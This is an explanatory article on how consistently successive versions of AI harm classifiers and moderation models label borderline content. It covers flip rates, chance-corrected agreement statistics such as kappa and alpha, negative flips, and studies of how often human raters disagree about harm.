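# Do successive AI model versions agree on borderline cases of harm?

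## What a borderline harm case is and who decides it

Online platforms and AI companies use AI models to label text, such as social network posts, requests to chatbots and chatbots' answers, as harmful or safe. A harm verdict is the label that a model or a person gives to an item of text. Many items are easy to label, such as a soup recipe (safe) or a threat to kill a named neighbour (harmful). A borderline case is an item on which informed people, applying the same rule, reach different verdicts. Developers replace their models every few months, and the new model may label an item harmful that the old one labelled safe.

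In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word used to insult men seen as effeminate. The caption stated that the author did not condone the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta, which owns Instagram, prohibited slurs but made exceptions for people who used one about themselves, used one in an empowering way, or quoted one to condemn it. Removing the post is defensible because it contains words that Meta lists as slurs, and some readers will take them as insults whatever the author meant. Leaving it up is also defensible, since the caption explains the purpose and the exceptions seem to cover it.

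Meta's moderators disagreed about whether to remove the post. According to *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's rulings on content, five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed it. One took no action, but was responding to a report of nudity and so may not have considered the slurs. Another removed the post, a third restored it on appeal, a fourth removed it again and a fifth upheld that removal. The Board called the removal a clear error. Meta does not require moderators to record their reasons, so nobody can tell whether the three who removed the post or upheld its removal considered the exceptions and rejected them, or didn't consider them at all. An item can therefore be borderline in practice even when whoever has the final say on the rule thinks there is a right answer.

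### Why informed people disagree

Some disagreement comes from vague rules. Meta, for example, allows its exceptions for slurs only where the user's intent is "clear". In the 2022 case, Meta told the Oversight Board that users are responsible for making their intent clear, while the Board held that context can make it clear without an explicit statement. Two moderators who favor different readings will disagree about the same pictures posted with no caption.

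In other cases the rule is clear enough but the facts are missing. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) deals with five posts that Meta removed and later restored, including a comment in which a Facebook user in Ecuador called another user "my cholo". People have long used the word to insult Indigenous and mestizo people from poorer backgrounds, but they also use it affectionately. The commenter explained that it was a greeting to a friend. Someone who knows them both would understand the comment, but a model that receives only the text has no information about their friendship. Even a bland sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" may be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms use language models against abuse.

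More context does not settle every case, because people can also disagree about which values matter more. Meta's published values include "Voice", meaning free expression, which the company limits to protect "Dignity" and "Safety". A reclaimed slur sets the speaker's voice against the dignity of a reader who has had the same word shouted at them. People the Oversight Board consulted on the Arabic post said that some audiences may still hear a word as a slur whatever the speaker intends. Two moderators could know everything about the post, interpret the rule the same way and still reach different decisions.

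What a company can do about an unstable verdict depends on why the case is borderline. If the rule is vague, the company can tighten it. If context is missing, it can give the model the whole conversation instead of a single comment. If values conflict, someone has to choose between them, and a new model may reflect a different choice from the old one without anyone announcing the change.

### From text to verdict

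To reach most automated verdicts, a model gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that represents its confidence that the text is harmful. Software then labels the text "harmful" if the score *s* is at or above a threshold *τ*, and "safe" otherwise.

A moderation endpoint is a company's online service that carries out these steps on text or images that developers submit. OpenAI's guide to its endpoint, *Moderation*, gives the result for a frame from a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence only. The violence category covers any depiction of death or injury, so the flag doesn't settle whether the frame is harmful. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. A film archive could defensibly allow this frame while a children's app blocks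 it.

The choice of threshold alone can decide whether a request is refused. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a system that screens requests to chatbots in Bangla, refuses any request whose unsafe score reaches 0.43. An alternative setting, meant to catch more unsafe requests, lowers the threshold to 0.35. The same model would therefore refuse a request that scores 0.40 at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. If a request falls below the threshold but the model gives no label a probability above 0.55, the system sends it for review.

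When a model's score for an item is close to the threshold, a small shift in its output can change the label. But such a score does not make the item borderline in the sense used above. A model may give 0.44 to a post that nobody would argue about, and 0.99 to one on which informed people split evenly.

*BanglaVeilGuard* is a guard model, which labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Some guard models use more complex rules than a single threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes one that scores each token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing. It labels the answer unsafe once one token's score reaches 0.975 or the scores of two tokens in a row reach 0.70, and later tokens cannot reverse the label. What happens next depends on the application around the guard model, which might stop the answer, replace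 the rest of it or send it for review.

Other developers have given borderline cases their own label. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team trained some models to lean towards "unsafe" and others towards "safe", then marked the training items on which they disagreed as controversial. This method uses disagreement between models as a proxy for disagreement between people, who may disagree about different items. In use, a strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and a loose mode counts them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival system, objects that this switch accepts or rejects all controversial content at once. Its system instead lets an administrator set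 a threshold between 0 and 1, along with the list of prohibited categories, for each request.

An LLM judge is a general large language model instructed to grade or label other text. OpenAI used such judges to test whether GPT-5's output was unsafe under company policy. A judge often gives its verdict in words, with no score to inspect, so the threshold is implicit in the wording of its instructions. Lenin and colleagues list several recent guard models, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard, that accept a policy written by whoever deploys them, which blurs the distinction between guard models and judges. Kath and colleagues report that a general language model is usually too slow and expensive to read every post on a large platform. Smaller models handle most posts, and the language model handles the grey area, which contains the borderline cases.

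### Labelling, refusing and producing harm

A harm verdict is different from a model's refusal of a request and from its production of harmful text. If someone asks a chatbot how arsonists start fires, a guard model may label the request harmful whether the chatbot refuses, gives a usable method or explains how investigators trace the cause of a fire. Lenin and colleagues use arson as an example, treating the request as harmful but a reply that declines or explains fire investigation as safe. They label replies by content alone, so a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then sets out the procedure is unsafe.

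A good refusal can also be mistaken for a harmful reply. OpenAI warns that its endpoint may flag a refusal because it mentions the harmful subject. For this reason, some developers measure refusal and safety separately. Qwen3Guard reports whether a reply is a refusal on a separate line from its safety label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports separate measurements of how often the model responds safely to difficult requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones.

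How often a model refuses requests or produces harmful output is only indirect evidence of what it would label harmful. A chatbot might decline to write a joke about a religious group but label the same joke safe when someone else has posted it. A study that finds a new model refuses more requests therefore does not show that the model would label more posts harmful.

### What changes with a new version

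A version change is the replacement of one model by a later one from the same family, meaning the line of models that one developer releases under one name. The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers inside the model that are set during training. The base model can change too. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, includes four generations of Meta's Llama Guard from 2023 to 2025 in its list of guard models, and each is built on a different base model, from Llama 2 to Llama 4. The generations share a name, a purpose and some of their training data.

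A new model can also change which posts an unchanged threshold blocks. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains that the company adjusted the new model's scores to reflect the likelihood that a text belongs in a category. A developer who had been blocking everything above 0.6 could keep that threshold and end up blocking different posts. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and tells developers that custom thresholds may need recalibration.

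A verdict can change because the written policy changes, even if the model stays the same. Early in 2025, a Facebook user in Kenya dismissed a politician's message as meant for "tugeges", a word Meta had added to its slur list a year earlier as an ethnic insult to Kikuyu people. Meta's automated system removed the comment. By then, many Kenyans were using the word for anyone who follows a politician blindly, according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. After the Board asked about the listing, Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, so it restored the comment.

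Anthropic can also update the software that surrounds a model while the weights stay fixed. Its *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which governs how the model picks each next word. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

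How much of this a user can keep fixed depends partly on which model name they use. A pinned version is a dated or numbered model whose weights the provider promises not to change. Anthropic makes that promise for every model ID, including recent ones without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, which developers often mistake for a pointer to the newest model. Other names are pointers, which the provider can move to a newer model. Google moves its "latest" names to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, while its "stable" names usually stay on the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that chat-latest moved to a newer model on 24 November 2026, seven weeks after its previous update. Some pointers go much longer without changing. The usual name for OpenAI's moderation endpoint is omni-moderation-latest, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*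 (2026) still described a model dated September 2024 as the company's moderation model. Pinning only postpones a change of model, because providers eventually retire old versions.

### What to compare, and who is affected

Suppose a guard model labelled the Arabic post safe in spring and its successor labels it harmful in autumn. This change of verdict on the same item is a flip, and the share of items whose verdict flips is the flip rate. A flip rate between versions is hard to interpret without a comparison. People disagree about such posts with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. The old model might also have given a different label if asked again, since language models often choose their words partly at random. The flip rate between two runs of the same model on the same items is the rerun baseline, and if a version change flips no more items than that, there is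 no sign that it altered anything. Rewording that preserves the meaning can also flip a verdict. Models from different families may disagree more than two versions of one family do, in which case changing supplier is the bigger risk. Researchers quantify all of these comparisons with measures of agreement, some of which correct for matches expected by chance.

A flip most directly affects the person being moderated. The Kenyan commenter's political remark stayed down for five months, and their account had a strike for just as long. The Arabic post was restored only because a Meta employee happened to notice its removal and escalated it, and the Oversight Board pointed out that this is far less likely to happen for posts in languages other than English.

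The damage is harder for researchers to see. Kath and colleagues describe language models labelling raw data on a scale that human annotators could not match. Suppose a researcher uses a model to track hateful posts over two years, and halfway through, the model's name starts to refer to a newer model. The researcher may then record a rise in hatred that comes from the change of model rather than from the posts.

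Developers who test their own models also depend on harm verdicts, and a wrong verdict can make a new model look worse than it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 on avoiding disallowed hateful output, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

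## How agreement between two classifiers is measured

Guard models, moderation endpoints, LLM judges and human moderators are classifiers, since they sort items into categories such as harmful and safe. To compare two classifiers, a researcher gives both the same items. Raw agreement is the share of items on which their verdicts match. For two versions of one model, the flip rate is 1 minus raw agreement.

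Because most content is harmless, raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose two versions each independently label a random 5% of posts harmful. Both will label 90.25% of posts safe (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.25% harmful (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree on 90.5% of posts. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) uses the same proportions to show that two people who agree on 90% of items may be agreeing less often than they would by chance.

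### Cohen's kappa and a worked example

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each classifier kept its own flag rate (the share of items it labels harmful) but assigned its flags at random. With flag rates *a* and *b*, *P*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is therefore the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below that.

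Suppose an old and a new version of a guard model judge the same 1,000 items, 900 clear and 100 borderline.

| Items | Both harmful | Both safe | Harmful, then safe | Safe, then harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (900) | 50 | 850 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Borderline (100) | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| All (1,000) | 80 | 880 | 20 | 20 | 96% | 0.78 |

Each version flags 100 of the 1,000 items overall, so chance agreement is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82, and κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78. Each version flags half of the borderline items, so chance agreement on those is 0.50, and κ = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

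The overall flip rate is 4%, but all 40 flips fall on the 100 items where the verdict was in doubt, so the flip rate among those borderline items is 40%. A developer could raise the overall agreement by adding easy items. With 9,900 clear items instead of 900, the same 40 flips would give an agreement of 99.6%. Readers can therefore learn little about borderline cases from an agreement figure for a whole test set unless the researcher also reports those cases separately.

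The flag rate, the share of posts removed, is even less informative. It is 10% before and after the change, even though 20 posts that used to be removed now stay up and 20 others are removed instead.

Real version changes can follow this pattern, at least on exam questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to a small Qwen 2.5 model and its Qwen 3 successor, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Scores rose by more than the estimated run-to-run noise on 306 questions and fell by more than that on 254. The median change among these questions was nine answers out of ten. The study measured correctness, not harm verdicts, so its rates may not carry over to moderation, but a small net change in flag rate could hide just as much change in individual verdicts.

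### When harm is rare

Kappa can also be close to zero with the same 96% agreement. In a second example, the two versions again judge 1,000 items, and 20 verdicts change from harmful to not harmful while 20 change the other way, but both versions call far fewer items harmful.

| | New version: harmful | New version: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: harmful | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Old version: safe | 20 | 959 | 979 |
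| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

Chance agreement is now (0.021 × 0.021) + (0.979 × 0.979) ≈ 0.959, which leaves almost no room to improve on chance, and kappa is about 0.03. Only the prevalence of harm (how common it is among the items) has changed, so no single cut-off for a "good" kappa could suit both tables.

Statisticians described this problem in the 1980s. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners decided from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

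Safety evaluations have the same problem. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess chatbot replies in English and in five translations. Some replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with automated decisions. One judge, Command-A, gave safety verdicts on those replies that agreed across languages 98.7% of the time, but the agreement corrected for chance was 0.09. Its verdicts on replies to requests about violence and other overt harms agreed less often, 94.6% of the time, yet the corrected figure was higher, at 0.37. GPT-4o-mini gave every reply in the first group the same safety verdict, which left its corrected agreement undefined because the formula divides zero by zero when the labels don't vary.

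Whether a low kappa is misleading in such cases depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the second table each version flags 21 items, but they share only one. The versions therefore disagree almost completely about which posts to remove, which matters to the people whose posts are removed. Kappa reflects this disagreement, while raw agreement doesn't. But an engineer who wants to know how many verdicts the update will change would get the same answer, 40, from both tables.

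One remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. The formula, given by Kowalska and colleagues, is twice the number of items that both classifiers put in a category, divided by the total number of times either of them used it. Agreement on "safe" is 98% in both tables, while agreement on "harmful" is 80% in the first and 5% in the second. These figures are easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.03.

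Other remedies adjust kappa itself, but they discard useful information. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2*P*ₒ − 1, which is just raw agreement on another scale, and it is 0.92 for both tables. Another coefficient, AC1, hardly changed with prevalence in the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plotted. The drawback of this stability is that AC1 is slightly higher for the second table (0.96) than for the first (0.95), even though the versions have only one flagged item in common in the second.

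Kappa also depends on whether more items flip in one direction than the other. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, call this effect bias and say that language researchers had largely neglected it. Suppose all 40 flips on the borderline items go from safe to harmful, so that the old version flags 30 of the 100 items and the new one flags 70. Raw agreement is still 60%, but chance agreement falls to 0.42 and kappa rises from 0.20 to 0.31, even though the new version flags more than twice as many items. McNemar's test, which checks whether flips favor one direction, would easily detect this shift, but it would detect no shift if 20 items flipped each way. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of flips in each direction.

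### Several versions and graded labels

Cohen's kappa handles only two classifiers. For more, such as the four generations of Llama Guard, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa, which starts from the share of pairs that agree on each item. If three of the four generations label a post harmful, three of the six possible pairs agree and the item scores 0.5. The average over all items replaces *P*ₒ in the formula, and *P*ₑ is calculated from how often the classifiers use each label overall. Artstein and Poesio point out that the name is a historical accident, because a coefficient that pools the labels extends the older Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Pooling removes the oddity with one-sided flips, so the result on the 100 borderline items is 0.20 whether the flips are balanced or all go one way.

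Krippendorff's alpha is more general. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Alpha is 0.095, barely above chance.

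Alpha works for any number of classifiers and can be computed when verdicts are missing, for example because a provider retired an old version before a researcher added the latest items. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others. If a researcher codes Qwen3Guard's three labels as 0 for safe, 1 for controversial and 2 for unsafe, and treats them as evenly spaced, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of the difference. A change from safe to unsafe then counts four times as much as a change from safe to controversial. The choice of scale affects the result. For a single set of verdicts, Krippendorff obtains an alpha of 0.743 when the labels are treated as unordered names, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

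### Negative flips

Developers usually want to know whether an update has broken something that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a negative flip. Their negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items tested.

Two copies of one image-recognition network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was correct on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy.

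Positive-congruent training is their term for any training method that aims to reduce errors and negative flips together. Their own version penalises the new model for departing from the old model's output, and in the main experiments the penalty was six times heavier on images the old model had got right. For a small network retrained on the same data, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues later found that adding training data was enough to cause negative flips in text classifiers. They reduced these flips by up to a factor of three by taking a weighted average of the old and new models' weights.

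In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to updates of large language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way for a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.74% and 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips). They then trained an add-on for the new model to match the old model wherever the add-on was about to predict a wrong word, and to match the new model everywhere else. This removed about 40% of these negative flips.

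Echterhoff and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake. Such a change is impossible when the only labels are harmful and safe, but it can happen when a classifier also names the type of harm. For example, the old version might file a fraudulent advert under "violence" and the new one under "hate". For summaries and other free text, they counted a negative flip whenever the new output was less similar to a reference text than the old output was.

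*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the negative flip rate to models that learn to decline questions, to limit how many correct answers they lose in the process. The original definition divides by all items, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the items that the old model got right. If the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 items and the new one gets 40 of those wrong, the negative flip rate is 4% by the original definition and 5% by Sheng and Lu's.

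### When no answer is correct

All these rates require a correct label for every item, and a borderline case doesn't have one that informed people agree on. A researcher could treat the majority verdict as correct, but when opinion is closely divided, that verdict can depend on who is asked. If 11 of 20 people call a post harmful, a change in the model's label from harmful to safe counts as a negative flip. Another 20 people might split 9 to 11, and the same change would then count as an improvement.

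A company can get around this by ruling on each item itself. Negative flips then measure departures from the company's rulings. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when correct labels are available, developers should choose LLM judges by accuracy rather than agreement. Without such labels, developers can measure only consistency, which doesn't guarantee good judgment. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can agree because they share a prejudice, and two versions trained on much the same data could easily share one.

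Researchers can still count flips in either direction and compare the total with the rerun baseline. Human verdicts help show how much each flip matters. If 18 of 20 people call a post harmful and the new version changes its verdict to safe, the model goes from agreeing with 18 of them to agreeing with two. If people split 10 to 10, a flip does not change how many of them the model agrees with. Adding up these gains and losses shows whether the new version has moved towards human opinion or away from it, without declaring either side correct. That sum can be zero even if every evenly divided post has flipped, so it can only supplement the flip rate.

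For models that give scores, the distance between the score and the threshold, |*s* − *τ*|, adds detail to the labels. With a threshold of 0.43, a move from 0.42 to 0.44 flips the label, while a much larger move from 0.05 to 0.40 does not (assuming that both versions' scores mean the same thing). Cacioli found a similar mismatch between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 by comparing single answers with ten repeated runs. Single answers changed between right and wrong on 329 questions, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change on 83 of those. Of the 425 questions that changed reliably in the repeated runs, 179 showed no change in the single answers.

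Items close to the threshold should flip more often, and some evidence from other tasks supports this. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), small margins between categories make image classifiers more prone to negative flips, in which a new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Sheng and Lu tested whether an old language model's low confidence could predict these flips. Given one question that flipped and one that didn't, the old model was less confident on the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time in a large multiple-choice test and 44% to 64% of the time in a small coding test, where 50% is chance. A harm verdict is more like a multiple-choice answer than a program, so closeness to the threshold is probably a useful warning sign, but some items far from it will flip too.

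### How the choice of items biases the result

Choosing borderline items by the old version's scores, for example by taking everything between 0.4 and 0.6, leaves out disputed posts with extreme scores. It also concentrates on items where the old version's verdict was least secure, so it will probably give a higher flip rate than a set of posts that people dispute. Choosing by the new version's scores would produce a different set and perhaps a different result.

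Testing only items from one side of a version's threshold can make a trend appear where there is none. In the 1,000-item example, each version flags exactly 100 items. A researcher who tests only the 100 that the old version flagged will find that the new version flags 80 of them, and may conclude that the new version is more lenient. Starting from the new version's 100 flagged items could lead to the opposite conclusion, since the old version flagged only 80 of those.

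Cacioli's questions show the same effect. Of the questions Llama 3 had nearly always got wrong, 163 reliably improved with Llama 3.1 and none got worse. Of those it had nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression toward the middle, because a question near one end of the scale has little room to move further in that direction. Extreme results are also partly due to luck, which does not repeat.

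Selecting items on which models disagree, as the Qwen team did to find "controversial" training examples, causes a related problem. If the items are chosen because the two versions being compared disagree on them, the flip rate is 100% by construction. If they are chosen because close relatives of those versions disagree, the flip rate is still likely to be too high.

A safer method is to choose items on which people disagree, and to fix the list before running either version. The human verdicts for the comparison should come from a different group of people than the one used to select the items, because posts chosen for splitting ten people five to five will, on average, split another ten less evenly.

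## How often people agree about harm, with each other and with themselves

To judge whether two versions of a model disagree too much, we need to know how much people disagree about the same kind of material. Most datasets are little help, because researchers usually collect only three to five labels per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. They had 123 people in the United States rate the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. They then discarded the ratings of 19 people who seemed careless, for example because they had answered suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

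The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy, each with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues combined the answers into an overall verdict, counting a rating as unsafe if it contained at least one "yes", as unsure if it contained an "unsure" but no "yes", and otherwise as safe. By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

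### Agreement in a large and varied panel

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings to test whether people agree more with members of their own demographic group than with outsiders. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group and a comparable coefficient for pairs of raters from different groups. The coefficient between men and women was 0.175. Given the overall shares of safe, unsafe and unsure ratings, this implies that a man and a woman picked at random would give the same answer on about 57% of the conversations, compared with about 48% by chance.

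Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that alpha may exaggerate the disagreement because it may correct too heavily when one answer is more common than the others. Measures such as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer came out much higher. The researchers also suggest that a large panel gives raters more chances to differ, but this reason seems weaker, since alpha averages over pairs of raters and adding similar people should not lower the average. In any case, 57% is low for a task with three possible answers, one of which hardly anyone used.

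The table shows some of the results by group. A ratio above 1 means that members of the group agreed more with each other than with everyone else.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine (Latin American) women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
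| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated the ratios to see which might be due to chance. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but combinations of gender and ethnicity did. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the whole panel chose it about twice as often. Only the white men's ratio, which was calculated from nine people, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

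Agreement within even the most united group was only 0.238. People of the same age, gender or ethnicity disagreed with each other nearly as much as they did with anyone else, so a company could not remove the disagreement by hiring a more uniform panel. Agreement was also low in a second dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media comments for offensiveness, which is related to harm but not the same thing. In six of the eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, but agreement within regions was still only 0.087 to 0.143.

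Each DICES conversation also has a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts checked. This label differed from the panel's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may notice breaches that other readers miss, or they may be stricter than the public. Where the expert and the majority disagree, a model that changed its verdict from unsafe to safe would be making an error by one standard and correcting an error by the other.

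### Why some datasets report high agreement

Other researchers report much higher agreement. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) is a safety test for Arabic language models, built mostly from existing collections of harmful requests. Two native Arabic-speaking safety experts independently judged whether each of 500 requests was harmful. They agreed on 94.4%, with a kappa of 0.82.

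The choice of items explains part of the gap. Both experts called 390 of the requests harmful, as expected from such a collection, and 82 safe, and they split on the other 28. They therefore disagreed on about a quarter of the 110 requests that at least one of them considered safe. Agreement was also lower for a set of 1,440 chatbot replies from the same project. Two experts agreed on whether a reply was safe 85.8% of the time (kappa 0.714), and this fell to 78.1% with three categories (kappa 0.598). Abdelnasser and colleagues had picked these replies so that at least one guard model had flagged about half of them, which probably brought in more doubtful cases.

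Narrow instructions also help raters agree. The SalamahBench experts answered one question about whether a request was harmful. DICES raters typically spent two minutes on a conversation and answered 16 questions, and a "yes" to any of them made the rating unsafe. If a rater had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, they would rate about 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

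Training annotators can greatly increase their agreement. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), two annotators labelled three batches of 100 tweets about the 2020 US election as hateful and offensive or not. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and added to the guidelines. Kappa was −0.02 for the first batch, 0.42 for the second and 0.73 for the third. They can't have been careless at the start, because in the first batch they already agreed well on the tweets' attitudes towards Trump and Biden (0.83 and 0.81). One addition to the guidelines was that name-calling counts as hateful and offensive. An annotator who thought a rude nickname was harmless could follow that rule without changing their mind, so some of the rise in kappa reflects agreement about the rule rather than about harm.

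*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a similar rise for posts about Myanmar. Average agreement within pairs of annotators, not corrected for chance, went from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round of labelling and feedback. Discussion does not always lead to agreement, however. The annotators in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a dataset for testing hate speech detectors, met at least twice for each language to discuss the guidelines and borderline cases, but often still couldn't agree.

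Larger collections of tweets give more modest figures. For the labels hateful, offensive and neutral, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 overall and 0.43 for Arabic, between the results for DICES and SalamahBench. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five Amharic speakers were unanimous on 39% of about 8,300 tweets. The rate was 49% for normal tweets, 38% for hateful ones and 31% for offensive ones. Unanimity is a demanding standard, though, since five people who each independently gave the usual label 83% of the time would all give it on only 39% of items.

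There is thus no general rate of human agreement to judge models by. A researcher who wants a baseline for a set of borderline posts needs people to rate those posts under the same rule the model receives.

### What better instructions would fix

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out why the DICES raters disagreed. They inferred the reasons from the raters' labels rather than asking the raters, because people often misreport the reasons for their own decisions. They drew up a list of concepts that might matter, such as "false factual claims presented as true", and had a language model mark which ones were present in each conversation. They then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and the set predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches and "safe" otherwise.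 They did the same for the expert labels to see which rules a rater seemed to follow and the experts didn't.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement. One is operational failure, in which the rater misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly. For example, some DICES raters labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. If people disagree about a conversation only because some of them judged the wrong speaker, it is not a borderline case.

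Another cause of disagreement is an ambiguous policy. In some conversations the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and in others it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled both responses safe, but some raters considered them unsafe, and the policy didn't clearly rule out that reading.

The remaining cause of disagreement is a difference in values. One user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education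 or less labelled it safe.

Better instructions and training should remove most operational failures, because a rater who has misread the task has no reason to insist on the misreading. They can also settle ambiguities, such as whether changing the subject is an acceptable reply to a conspiracy theory, but a rater who thinks a polite change of subject encourages the user will still think so. They would not remove differences in values, and can at most get raters to apply the company's values instead of their own.

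Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is blurry. In their flat-earth conversation, the chatbot also changes the subject, so the example could equally well count as a gap in the policy.

The study does not show how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. Its rules are also approximate. When Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels that language models had given to two other datasets, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels. They also used the ratings of all 123 DICES participants, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so misreadings of the task may be more common in the ratings they analyzed than in those of the other 104 participants.

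### The same person, asked again

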